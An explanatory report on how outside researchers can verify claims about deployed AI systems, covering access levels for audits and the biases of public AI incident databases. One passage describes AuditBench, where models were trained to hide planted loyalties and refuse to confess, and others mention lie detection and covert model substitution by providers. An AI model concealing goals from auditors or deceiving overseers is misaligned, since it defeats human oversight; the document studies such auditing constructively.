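# How much can outside researchers verify about deployed AI from public information?

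## What does it mean to verify a claim about a deployed AI system from outside?

Outside verification means checking, without special permission from the companies involved, claims about AI systems in public use. Academics, journalists, civil society groups and ordinary customers all do it. They work from public information, which is anything that anyone can read, buy or query, including news reports, company documents and paid access to the models. Of the companies behind a system, the developer trains the model, the provider serves it to customers, and the deployer builds it into a product, though one company often does all three.

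Most third-party assessment of AI currently relies on public material, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for professional audits of the leading AI companies. The proposal uses "verify" to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and "evaluate" to mean measuring or characterising something. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines a claim as verifiable if it is falsifiable and if evidence and arguments can make it more or less likely, so verification does not require certainty. Under this definition, "our model is safe" is not verifiable until someone says what would count against it.

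### The model and the system around it

Users rarely interact with a model alone. They use a deployed system, which consists of one or more models together with instructions, tools, serving settings and, in some cases, filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

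A system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's question, can greatly change a model's behaviour. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design, using one fixed system prompt. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The study then tested five of the models with four other system prompts and a smaller set of questions. Refusal rates changed by 27 to 87 percentage points for the three models from companies other than Anthropic, and by at most 6.7 points for the two Anthropic models.

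Of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8% also carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues conclude that these refusals come from the service a request passes through, not from the model's weights (its learned numbers). That is plausible, but training can also teach a model a stock refusal, and queries alone do not show which explanation is right.

Documents can also leave it unclear which parts of a system a claim covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers of a written safety argument from Google DeepMind could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails.

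### Four kinds of claim

Claims about deployed systems differ in where the facts lie.

A serving claim is about which model, and which version of it, answers a customer's request. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider can save money by quietly substituting a smaller or compressed model for the advertised one, which would make the claim false. The model runs on the provider's servers, but its replies may contain clues to which model it is.

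A behaviour claim is about how the system responds, for instance how often it refuses, errs or treats two groups differently. Anyone with an account can observe behaviour, but only on the inputs they think to try.

Conduct claims are about what the company did, for example that it ran certain tests before release, installed certain safeguards or protected its weights from theft. The facts are in internal records and staff members' memories, so outsiders can't learn them by querying the system.

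Outcome claims concern whether a system harmed someone, or how often such harm occurs. The evidence is spread across victims, courts, hospitals and company logs. Calculating a frequency also requires a figure for exposure, meaning the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred, and companies rarely publish one.

A single sentence can contain both a claim about a developer's conduct and a claim about outcomes, as in "We tested the model thoroughly and misuse is rare." Evidence for one claim does little to support the other.

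### Four grades of support

Suppose a developer announces that model X refuses 99% of dangerous requests. This claim can have one of four grades of support: the developer has only asserted it, the developer has documented it in detail, an independent source has corroborated it, or an outsider has reproduced it.

Suppose first that the figure appears only in a launch post. Readers learn that the company is willing to vouch for it publicly, but not what the company counted as a dangerous request, whether it counted a warning followed by a partial answer as a refusal, or whether the filters were on during the test.

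The developer might fill those gaps by listing the prompts, settings and scoring method in a system card, its own document on the model's properties, tests and risks. The number of prompts alone affects how precise the result is. If the model refused 99 of 100 prompts, a 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate runs from about 94.6% to 99.8%. With 990 refusals out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 98.2% to 99.5%.

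The scoring method can matter even more. Testers often have a second AI model judge the replies, and the choice of judge can change the results. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a study of safety across languages, compared two judges on 2,376 replies from Google's Gemini. They agreed on whether a reply was a refusal in 97.9% of cases, but one put the rate of unsafe help at 6.4% and the other at 17.4%. So a refusal rate may be fairly robust, while the rate of unsafe help, which matters more to a worried reader, depends heavily on the judge. Even a detailed system card is also still the company's own account of its system.

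Corroborating a claim requires a source that has its own evidence. A government institute that ran its own tests adds a good deal of support, as would an employee who saw the original results, but a news story that repeats the system card adds none. Some sources are more independent than others. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. The same caution applies to embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with access to a company's internal systems.

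To reproduce the claim, an outsider would send the original prompts through the API (the paid programming interface), score the replies the same way and get roughly 99%. But the developer may withhold the prompts, since a published list of dangerous requests could help an attacker. The model may also have changed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) stress in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that replication needs continued access to the same model after newer versions replace it.

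If the outsider instead writes 500 new prompts and measures 91%, the result is a real finding about the system, but it does not refute the developer's claim, because the new prompts cover a different set of "dangerous" requests. If the original prompts yield 91%, the disagreement is more serious, because either the system has changed, the scoring differs, or the developer misreported its result.

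Not every claim can reach the top grade. Outsiders can rerun a behaviour test, but not a company's internal safety review or an accident, so corroboration is usually the best available evidence for claims about conduct and outcomes. Reproducing the 99% result would not settle the outcome question, because only the company knows how many dangerous requests arrive. If a million arrive, a 1% failure rate lets 10,000 through.

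### How far an outsider can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the levels of access that much later work uses. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model, including its weights, its activations (intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) and the ability to train it further. Outside-the-box access covers the context around the model, including training data, code, internal test results and help from the developer's staff.

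Researchers do not use the term "grey-box" uniformly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies it to an investigator who has a deployment's logs and system prompts but not the model's weights.

Public information consists of black-box access, whatever documents the company chooses to publish, and occasionally some word probabilities. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) likewise places external researchers and civil society at the black-box level, trusted third-party auditors at the grey-box level, and internal teams at the white-box level.

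Even without access to a model's internals, invited evaluators can have advantages over researchers who test the commercial product. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can let invited evaluators query a version without refusals or filters. The commercial product has guardrails that may hide what the model can do, and rate limits that keep the sample small.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing is too weak for a rigorous audit, mainly because a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Queries can therefore reveal failures but cannot rule them out without further assumptions. The results also depend on which prompts the tester chooses, and a developer who knows the test can fix those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

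Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user, to show what deeper access adds. With queries alone, an auditor can only collect cases in which the model does not pander to conservatives or liberals. With access to the activations, the auditor could check whether they contain any information about the user's politics. Finding none would be much stronger evidence that the model does not pander, because it would have no such information to tailor its answers to. Casper and colleagues also address the worry that deeper access could leak trade secrets. They say developers can offer interfaces that run such tests without releasing the weights, provide secure rooms on their own premises, and use confidentiality terms like those for financial auditors.

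*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) formalizes the problem of untried inputs. Suppose a model behaves differently when an input has a feature that is common in real use but rare in testing. If one test input in 10,000 has the feature, a tester who sends 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of never triggering the different behavior (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90).

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) defend black-box access, which they regard as the necessary minimum for an audit and think has merits of its own. An output is definitely attributable to the system, while evidence from code or training data is less conclusive. Queries expose no proprietary code, the same test works on systems of different design, and repeating it takes comparatively few resources. They concede that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed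 good practice, which means that queries cannot verify most claims about conduct.

Later experiments suggest that seeing inside a model is not always better. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted hidden behaviours, such as a geopolitical loyalty, in 56 language models and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then had ten guesses at what each model was hiding. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat. The best black-box tools, which used a helper model to generate many varied prompts, raised that to between 52% and 58%, higher than with any white-box tool.

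Members of the public can't use the winning tools through a chat window, because the tools need more control over the input format, such as the ability to write the start of the model's reply. The tools also lost most of their advantage on the models that were hardest to audit, and even the best one failed in 42% of runs.

The newest study suggests that the dispute has no single answer. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied an auditor's access, number of queries and computing power on three tasks:

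- Measuring how differently a classifier treats two groups. Given enough computing power, extra queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access gained only 0.01 to 0.03.
- Detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance, however many queries it had. Access to the internals improved detection.
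- Detecting lies by language models, scored so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no view of the internal layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of an auditor with 100 transcripts and one internal layer. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, even auditors with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67.

The first two tasks used small artificial classifiers, so the numbers are weak evidence about commercial chatbots, but the reason for the pattern probably applies to them too. A gap between groups is an average of outputs, so an auditor can measure it from the outputs alone. An auditor who suspects that the outputs are false needs something else to check them against. Black-box evidence is therefore best for measuring how often visible behaviour occurs. Casper and colleagues' objection applies most strongly to claims that something never happens or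 that the company has been honest.

### Public records and their errors

Outsiders draw on four main kinds of evidence. Incident databases collect reports, mostly from the news, of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Developers publish model cards and system cards about their own systems. Company scorecards grade developers against a list of criteria. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives weighted marks for criteria such as how precisely a company's safety policy defines its safeguards. API queries test a deployed model directly.

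Incident databases and scorecards are both trackers, which are records that outsiders maintain about AI systems or companies. A tracker's precision is the share of its entries that are correct, and its recall is the share of relevant real events that it contains.

Imagine a year with 200 real AI incidents and a tracker with 50 entries. On inspection, 40 entries describe real AI incidents, and the other 10 are duplicates or ordinary software faults. Precision is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Recall is 40 out of 200, or 20%. Now divide the real incidents into dramatic ones, such as crashes, and diffuse ones, such as wrongly refused benefits:

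| Type of incident | Real events | Events in the tracker | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| Diffuse | 150 | 8 | 5% |
| All | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The difference between 64% and 5% is selection bias, the error that occurs when some events are more likely than others to be recorded. The direction of the bias in this example is realistic. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that databases built from news tend to over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse harm.

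A researcher can estimate the tracker's precision by rechecking a sample of its entries, but estimating its recall requires a second source on the events it missed. Selection bias is easy to overlook for the same reason. Of the tracker's 40 genuine entries, 80% describe dramatic incidents, while the true share among all AI incidents is 25%. Collecting more stories from the same newspapers would not bring the estimate any closer to the true share.

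## How much AI harm do public incident databases record?

Researchers who study AI incidents often work from three public databases: the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the Responsible AI Collaborative; the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD); and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. All three depend heavily on the news, so they miss harms that no journalist covers, and AIM in particular can count a widely covered harm several times.

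### How the databases work

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to AIID. Editors then decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. They define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an example of a near harm.

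Mengesha and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. By the end of July, its numbering had reached Incident 1618, according to *AI Incident Roundup* by AIID editor Atherton (2026).

AIAAIC works similarly. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes both databases as collections of editor-reviewed public reports, mostly from news and trade media. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled all three databases in September 2026 and counted 2,872 distinct incidents since 2016 in AIID and AIAAIC together.

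AIM is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it works in four steps:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event".
2. A language model reads a summary of each event that has an AI-related tag. It labels the event an incident (AI led to harm), a hazard (AI could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated. A larger model then rechecks the events that remain.
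3. The models also label each article separately. The event takes the most common label among its articles, and AIM drops it if none of them describes an incident or hazard.
4. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model judges whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, AIM gains a new entry.

AIM adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to become a separate event. If a chatbot user dies in March, the family sues in October and the company settles a year later, news coverage of that one death can produce three entries unless the fourth step links them. The OECD also says it does not independently verify the articles.

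Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM as of spring 2026. According to OECD figures, the combined total was about 17,629 in mid-September and about 19,565 in early December, a rise of roughly 25 entries a day between those dates.

### From harm to database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass before it appears in a public database. If 80% of events passed each stage, only about 26% would appear in the database (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26).

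The table compares two kinds of harm, using invented pass rates. Each rate applies to the events that passed the stage before.

| Stage | What must happen | Fatal robotaxi crash | Unfair credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | 100% | 30% |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI played a part | 95% | 30% |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 100% | 50% |
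| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 90% | 20% |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 95% | 30% |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 100% | 90% |
| **All six** | | **81%** | **0.24%** |

If 1,000 events of each kind occurred, the database would contain about 812 crashes and two credit cases. A reader who assumed these counts reflected how often the events happen would think crashes were more than 300 times as common.

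The two columns follow examples from Mengesha and colleagues. A fatal crash is likely to be recorded because it leaves an obvious victim, a damaged vehicle and a regulator's investigation. Their example of an incident unlikely to be recorded is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Each applicant sees only a refusal, nobody can afford to sue, and no journalist takes an interest. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Other cases fall between these extremes, such as algorithmic discrimination revealed by a lawsuit.

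Better news-gathering would help with only one of the six stages. If a new search tool raised the capture rate for credit cases from 30% to 60%, the database would still hold only about five of the 1,000 cases.

### Which harms get in

A recent search by Atherton, an AIID editor, gives a rough idea of how much the databases miss at the capture stage. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local news. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that AIID added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Local media had already reported these events, but outlets elsewhere had paid them little or no attention. Atherton warns that such clusters partly reflect what editors chose to research and do not measure how often harm occurs. Other small countries probably have similar incidents that nobody has looked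 for.

Language is part of the reason AIID misses some incidents. Some contributors use translation tools to find stories in other languages, according to Mengesha and colleagues, but most submit articles they come across in their own reading. What the database records therefore depends partly on what a fairly small group of people reads. By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had sent 84% of AIID's 5,866 submissions. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people in this group had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one. The most prolific were current or former AIID editors.

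Because the staff is small, the record also depends on how much time editors have. AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, which Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) attribute in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* to limits in data collection, not to a real decline in incidents. Many incidents are also added late. In mid-2026, for example, AIID added a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. In the pooled data of Allmendinger and colleagues, among incidents where both dates are known, the date listed in a database is a median of 117 days after the harm began, and in a quarter of cases the gap exceeds 485 days.

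Incident databases can also miss slow and private harms, because there may never be an event to report. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from AIM. The most common specific harm to an individual child was sexualisation, with 316 incidents, mostly synthetic images or other depictions. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79. Jiao and colleagues caution against concluding that sexualisation is the more common harm, since emotional dependence builds up in private and rarely produces anything a newspaper would report.

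One of the study's cases shows how such a harm gets into the databases. A 14-year-old formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot over several months, and the case became public after the teenager died by suicide. Similar attachments that end less badly would not appear in the databases. The study has no independent measure of how common they are, so it gives good reason to expect undercounting but cannot show how large the undercount is.

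Specialised databases can have a different bias. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) built *The Agent Incident Registry* to track failures of AI agents, systems that act through tools such as email, web browsers or code. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and researchers' disclosures as well as news, and found 602 candidates, which they reduced to 487 records by merging duplicates.

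Many of these records describe security flaws that researchers demonstrated without harming anyone. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action, 24% involved realised harm. That share rose to 40% when Kumar and colleagues excluded the ten websites that had supplied the most records, because several of those sites published mainly demonstrations.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that counts in the registry reflect who publishes, so a company with a good disclosure programme can look worse than one that publishes nothing. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. This is a conflict of interest, but the test with the ten largest sources weakens their headline figure and gives no obvious commercial advantage.

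### When the count is too high

The databases can also overcount. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID and AIM for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm among US users or failed to discourage it. AIM returned 77 matches for 2025. Three remained after the researchers removed duplicates and composite entries (articles about a trend or a general danger instead of a single event).

AIID returned 12 matches for the same year. Six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composites. AIID therefore held more individual cases than the larger database, although its six include cases of suicidal thoughts as well as physical self-harm.

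Composite entries cause even more trouble when researchers count the harms inside each entry. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to count the harms in the 12 AIID matches, which gave a total between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of these came from two composite entries. One concerned OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other concerned an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm.

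Even so, the same databases greatly undercount this harm. Using OpenAI's published figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots responded badly in about 4 million US conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's rates to every company's chatbots, and it counts bad responses, a much broader category than deaths or injuries. But even if the estimate were 100 times too high, the true number would be about 40,000, compared with six individual cases in AIID and three in AIM.

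AIM held roughly 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026, but its total shrinks when the reports are checked. For their pooled data, Allmendinger and colleagues used language models to screen AIM's reports for actual harm in which AI had played a part, and to merge reports of the same incident. This left 6,129 incidents since 2016 that were not already in AIID or AIAAIC.

The difference shows that the headline total is a poor estimate of the number of harms. For example, one AIM entry from September 2026 is titled "China's Spy Chief Warns of AI-Driven National Security Threats", which describes a warning but no particular harm. The difference is not an error rate, because AIM collects hazards on purpose and some of its entries dropped out only because the other databases already covered them.

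Even in a clean list, the total depends on what editors count as one incident. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could treat the whole affair as one incident or each family's case as a separate one. The scandal also has no clear start or end date. AIID has a single entry for Discord's reported wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users and a single entry for scammers' attempt to deceive one couple with a fake picture of their missing puppy, so the two count equally in its total.

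Finally, many entries describe allegations. AIID's definition requires only an alleged harm, and Richards and colleagues note that AIID asks contributors for a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. Most of the titles that Atherton lists for mid-2026 contain a word such as "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly". It may be unclear whether the harm happened, whether AI caused it or whether AI was involved at all. In one entry, a Tesla driver reportedly said that a driver-assistance mode was on during a fatal crash. If the driver was wrong, the crash does not belong in an AI database.

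Outsiders often cannot settle doubts about a reported incident. AIID began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents since then had one. Allmendinger and colleagues count a harm alleged in a lawsuit or complaint as reported, so their merged total is uncertain too. This policy is reasonable for a database because waiting for a verdict would exclude most cases for years. But the total is a count of reported incidents, and the share that an investigation would confirm is unknown.

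### Estimating what is missing

When two incomplete lists cover the same events, their overlap can give an estimate of how many events both have missed. Ecologists use this method, capture-recapture, to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to correct incomplete disease records. If the lists hold n1 and n2 incidents and share m, the estimated total is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose database A holds 300 incidents, database B holds 500, and 150 appear in both. B contains half of A's incidents. If A's incidents are typical, B should also contain about half of all incidents, so the total would be about 1,000 (300 × 500 / 150). Together the databases hold 650 different incidents (300 + 500 − 150), so they would be missing about 350.

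The weak point is the assumption that A's incidents are typical, or more precisely that being in A does not make an incident any likelier to be in B. Databases that read the same newspapers violate it. Suppose the true total is 1,500, made up of 900 widely reported incidents and 600 that hardly anyone reported:

| | True number | In A | In B | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely reported | 900 | 280 | 480 | 149.3 |
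| Barely reported | 600 | 20 | 20 | 0.7 |
| All | 1,500 | 300 | 500 | 150 |

The databases have the same sizes and overlap as before, so the formula again gives a total of 1,000 incidents, which implies that the databases have missed 350. They have actually missed 850. In the formula, a large overlap implies that the databases have found most incidents, but here the overlap is large because both draw on the same well-publicised events.

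In the extreme case, one list copies the other. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* by MIT (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to reclassify AIID's reports. The tracker and AIID would overlap almost completely, so comparing them would lead to an estimate that almost no incidents are missing.

Events that neither database could catch do not affect the estimate. If another 2,000 people lost access to credit because of a faulty model and no one reported it, n1, n2 and m would stay the same, and so would the estimate. Kumar and colleagues say of their own registry that they cannot tell from the duplicates they found across overlapping sources how many events nobody disclosed.

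Errors in the lists, by contrast, usually inflate the estimate. If 100 of B's 500 entries are duplicates, the correct estimate is 300 × 400 / 150, or 800, rather than 1,000. If the researcher fails to match 50 of the 150 shared incidents, perhaps because the two databases describe them differently, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,500.

The pooled data of Allmendinger and colleagues come close to allowing a real calculation. One list would be the 2,872 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC. The other would be AIM, with the 6,129 incidents that only it contained plus the m incidents that it shared with the first list. These two totals do not determine m, but they show how much depends on it:

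| Shared incidents (m) | AIM's total (6,129 + m) | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6,629 | about 38,100 |
| 1,000 | 7,129 | about 20,500 |
| 2,000 | 8,129 | about 11,700 |

The estimate would remain uncertain even with an exact value for m. Allmendinger and colleagues told their language models to keep records apart when in doubt, because a wrong merge erases an incident while a missed one only leaves a duplicate. That is sensible for building a dataset, but every missed match lowers m and raises the estimate. Shared news sources raise m and lower the estimate, and nobody has measured the size of either error. The databases also define incidents differently. AIID includes near harms while AIM's incidents require actual harm, so some AIID entries could never appear among AIM's incidents.

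The lowest total the formula can give here is 9,001, the number of incidents already in the pooled data, and only if AIM covered every incident in the other two databases. About 9,000 is therefore a reasonable minimum for reported incidents since 2016, though that count may include leftover duplicates and unproven allegations. The databases offer no comparable basis for an upper limit. A second list that did not depend on the news would give a better estimate, and mandatory reports provide such a list for a few harms, such as crashes of automated vehicles in the United States.

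## Can incident counts show whether AI is becoming safer?

Not on their own. The number of incidents in a database depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to record the harm:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance of being recorded

Suppose people use a chatbot a million times in a year, 100 of those uses cause harm, and a database picks up 10% of the harms. It gains 10 incidents that year and 20 the next. Any of the last three rows below would produce that doubling:

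| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Total harms | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 100 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| More use, safer chatbot | 4 million | 50 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| More press attention | 1 million | 100 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| More dangerous chatbot | 1 million | 200 | 200 | 10% | 20 |

With more use and a safer chatbot, harm per use halves while the count doubles.

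The trend in harm is easier to estimate than the total, because the share of harms a database records cancels out if it stays constant. If the database misses 90% of harms in both years, a doubled count means that harm doubled. If use grew fourfold over the same period, harm per use halved (2 / 4 = 0.5). This calculation requires knowing how fast use grew and assuming that the recorded share stayed the same. That assumption is risky because what gets recorded depends on journalists' interest and editors' time, which can change from year to year.

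*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, divides an incident index by a usage index for leading AI systems as a whole. The incident index averages AI Incident Database entries, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about moderation and banned accounts. The usage index combines active users, messages, computing volume and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose about 3.8-fold and the usage index about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by 80%. The fall persisted in 44 of the 45 variants that left out one or two of the data series.

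Leaving out data series does not test whether the share of harms that get recorded has changed, though. If harm per use had stayed the same while that share fell to a fifth of its earlier level, the indices would look the same as they do now. Trout and colleagues suspect that AIID misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become routine and less newsworthy.

Their only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller change. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the rate per message fell by about 12%. This fall is hard to interpret because better detection finds more violations and many of the moderation actions prevented harm. The indices are good evidence that use is growing faster than recorded problems, but weak evidence that AI is becoming safer per use.

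### Asking about one harm at a time

Mengesha and colleagues propose a more careful method, which starts with a narrow "monitoring question" that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. One of their examples is how many conversations per calendar year involve a US user seeking support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it.

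The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available:

- Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash reports.
- Tier 2 combines partial sources into an estimate.
- Tier 3 relies on experts to give a plausible range.
- Tier 4 is abstention, for cases where the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

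Incident databases mostly give a lower bound on harm, since the true number of harms can't be smaller than the number recorded. Judging whether AI is becoming safer also requires an estimate of exposure, meaning how much people use AI, and the conclusion is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates.

The two trends together place the harm in one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
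|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

A harm is "unclassifiable" if either trend is within about 5% of flat or its direction is too uncertain to determine. The categories do not describe total harm, so a "mitigating" harm can still affect more people each year if exposure grows faster than harm per exposure falls.

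Mengesha and colleagues abstain from a verdict in three of their five cases. The first is AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50, but breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and no public source counts failed attacks. The second is wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. Only a few cases a year become public, and no one keeps a full count of searches by state and local police. The third is investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images, video or audio), where many victims never complain. Abstaining is useful here because it shows what data someone would need to collect.

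### Are chatbots handling self-harm better?

For the chatbot question, Mengesha and colleagues found no direct measurement, so they built an estimate in three steps:

1. They estimated the number of US users. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, of whom about 18% were in the United States. Scaling up by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic, which fell from roughly 75% to 60%, gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
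2. They estimated the number of relevant conversations. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying this rate to every chatbot and every week gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They estimated the share of bad replies. From OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT on difficult conversations about self-harm, they inferred that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Again they applied these shares to every chatbot.

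This gave the figure mentioned earlier of about 4 million harmful conversations in 2025, up from about 2.4 million in 2024. Total harm rose by two-thirds, but exposure tripled, so harm per exposure fell from 60% (2.4 / 4) to 33% (4 / 12), or to about 0.56 times its 2024 level. The category is therefore "mitigating".

The assumption that OpenAI's figures hold for every chatbot affects the totals most. If the 0.15% should be 0.3%, both years' totals double, but the ratio between them stays at 0.56. The ratio depends almost entirely on the shares of bad replies, because the number of harmful conversations is the number of relevant conversations multiplied by those shares.

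Other chatbots may not have improved as ChatGPT did. If ChatGPT handled two-thirds of the relevant conversations in 2025 and the other chatbots still gave bad replies 60% of the time, the overall share of bad replies would be about 42%. Even if every reply from the other chatbots was bad, the overall share would be about 56%, still below 60%. The overall share therefore probably fell, provided that the other chatbots were no better than ChatGPT in 2024 and that web traffic fairly reflects where these conversations happen.

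However, web traffic may be a poor guide. Companion apps such as Character.AI have far fewer users than ChatGPT, but Mengesha and colleagues note that they are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with users. Most of the high-profile suicide cases involve teenagers. An app with few users would have little weight in this estimate, even if many of them were in distress.

The larger weakness is the evidence on ChatGPT itself. OpenAI tested deliberately difficult conversations rather than a sample of real ones, so the improvement in ordinary use could be larger or smaller. It published some results only as charts or relative changes, and none for models before GPT-4o, so the figure for early 2024 is an extrapolation. Outsiders cannot check any of this against real conversations.

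Mengesha and colleagues express their uncertainty as weights of 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. To calculate these weights, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values within those margins and classified each draw.

On the paper's own assumptions, the chance that harm per conversation fell is nearer 80% than the 58.6% given for "mitigating". In a recalculation with the rounded inputs, harm per exposure falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14% and stays roughly flat in the rest. The 58.6% is lower because the method deducts for disagreement between draws. It treats only the difference between 82% and 14%, about 68%, as classifiable, and divides that between "mitigating" and "escalating" in proportion to their shares of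 the draws.

But those assumptions are rough. The researchers chose the factors of 2 and 1.5 by judgement. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, but here the harm estimate was calculated from the exposure estimate, so an error in the number of users would largely cancel out. The weights are best read as "probably improving, on OpenAI's figures", and their decimal places mean little.

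### Correcting for late reports and media attention

Mengesha and colleagues mostly avoid relying on the incident databases. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the databases' counts with methods that health agencies use for incomplete disease records.

The researchers correct incident counts for reporting delay. If past records show that 40% of incidents reach the database within a month, and four are recorded for last month, the true figure is probably about ten. Without this correction, the most recent months nearly always look like an improvement. The researchers also correct for publicity by estimating how closely incident counts follow public interest, measured by Google searches, and removing the part that follows it. Where a measure of exposure exists, they divide the counts by it.

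Software then assigns each month to one of six phases, according to the level of incidents and their recent trend. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

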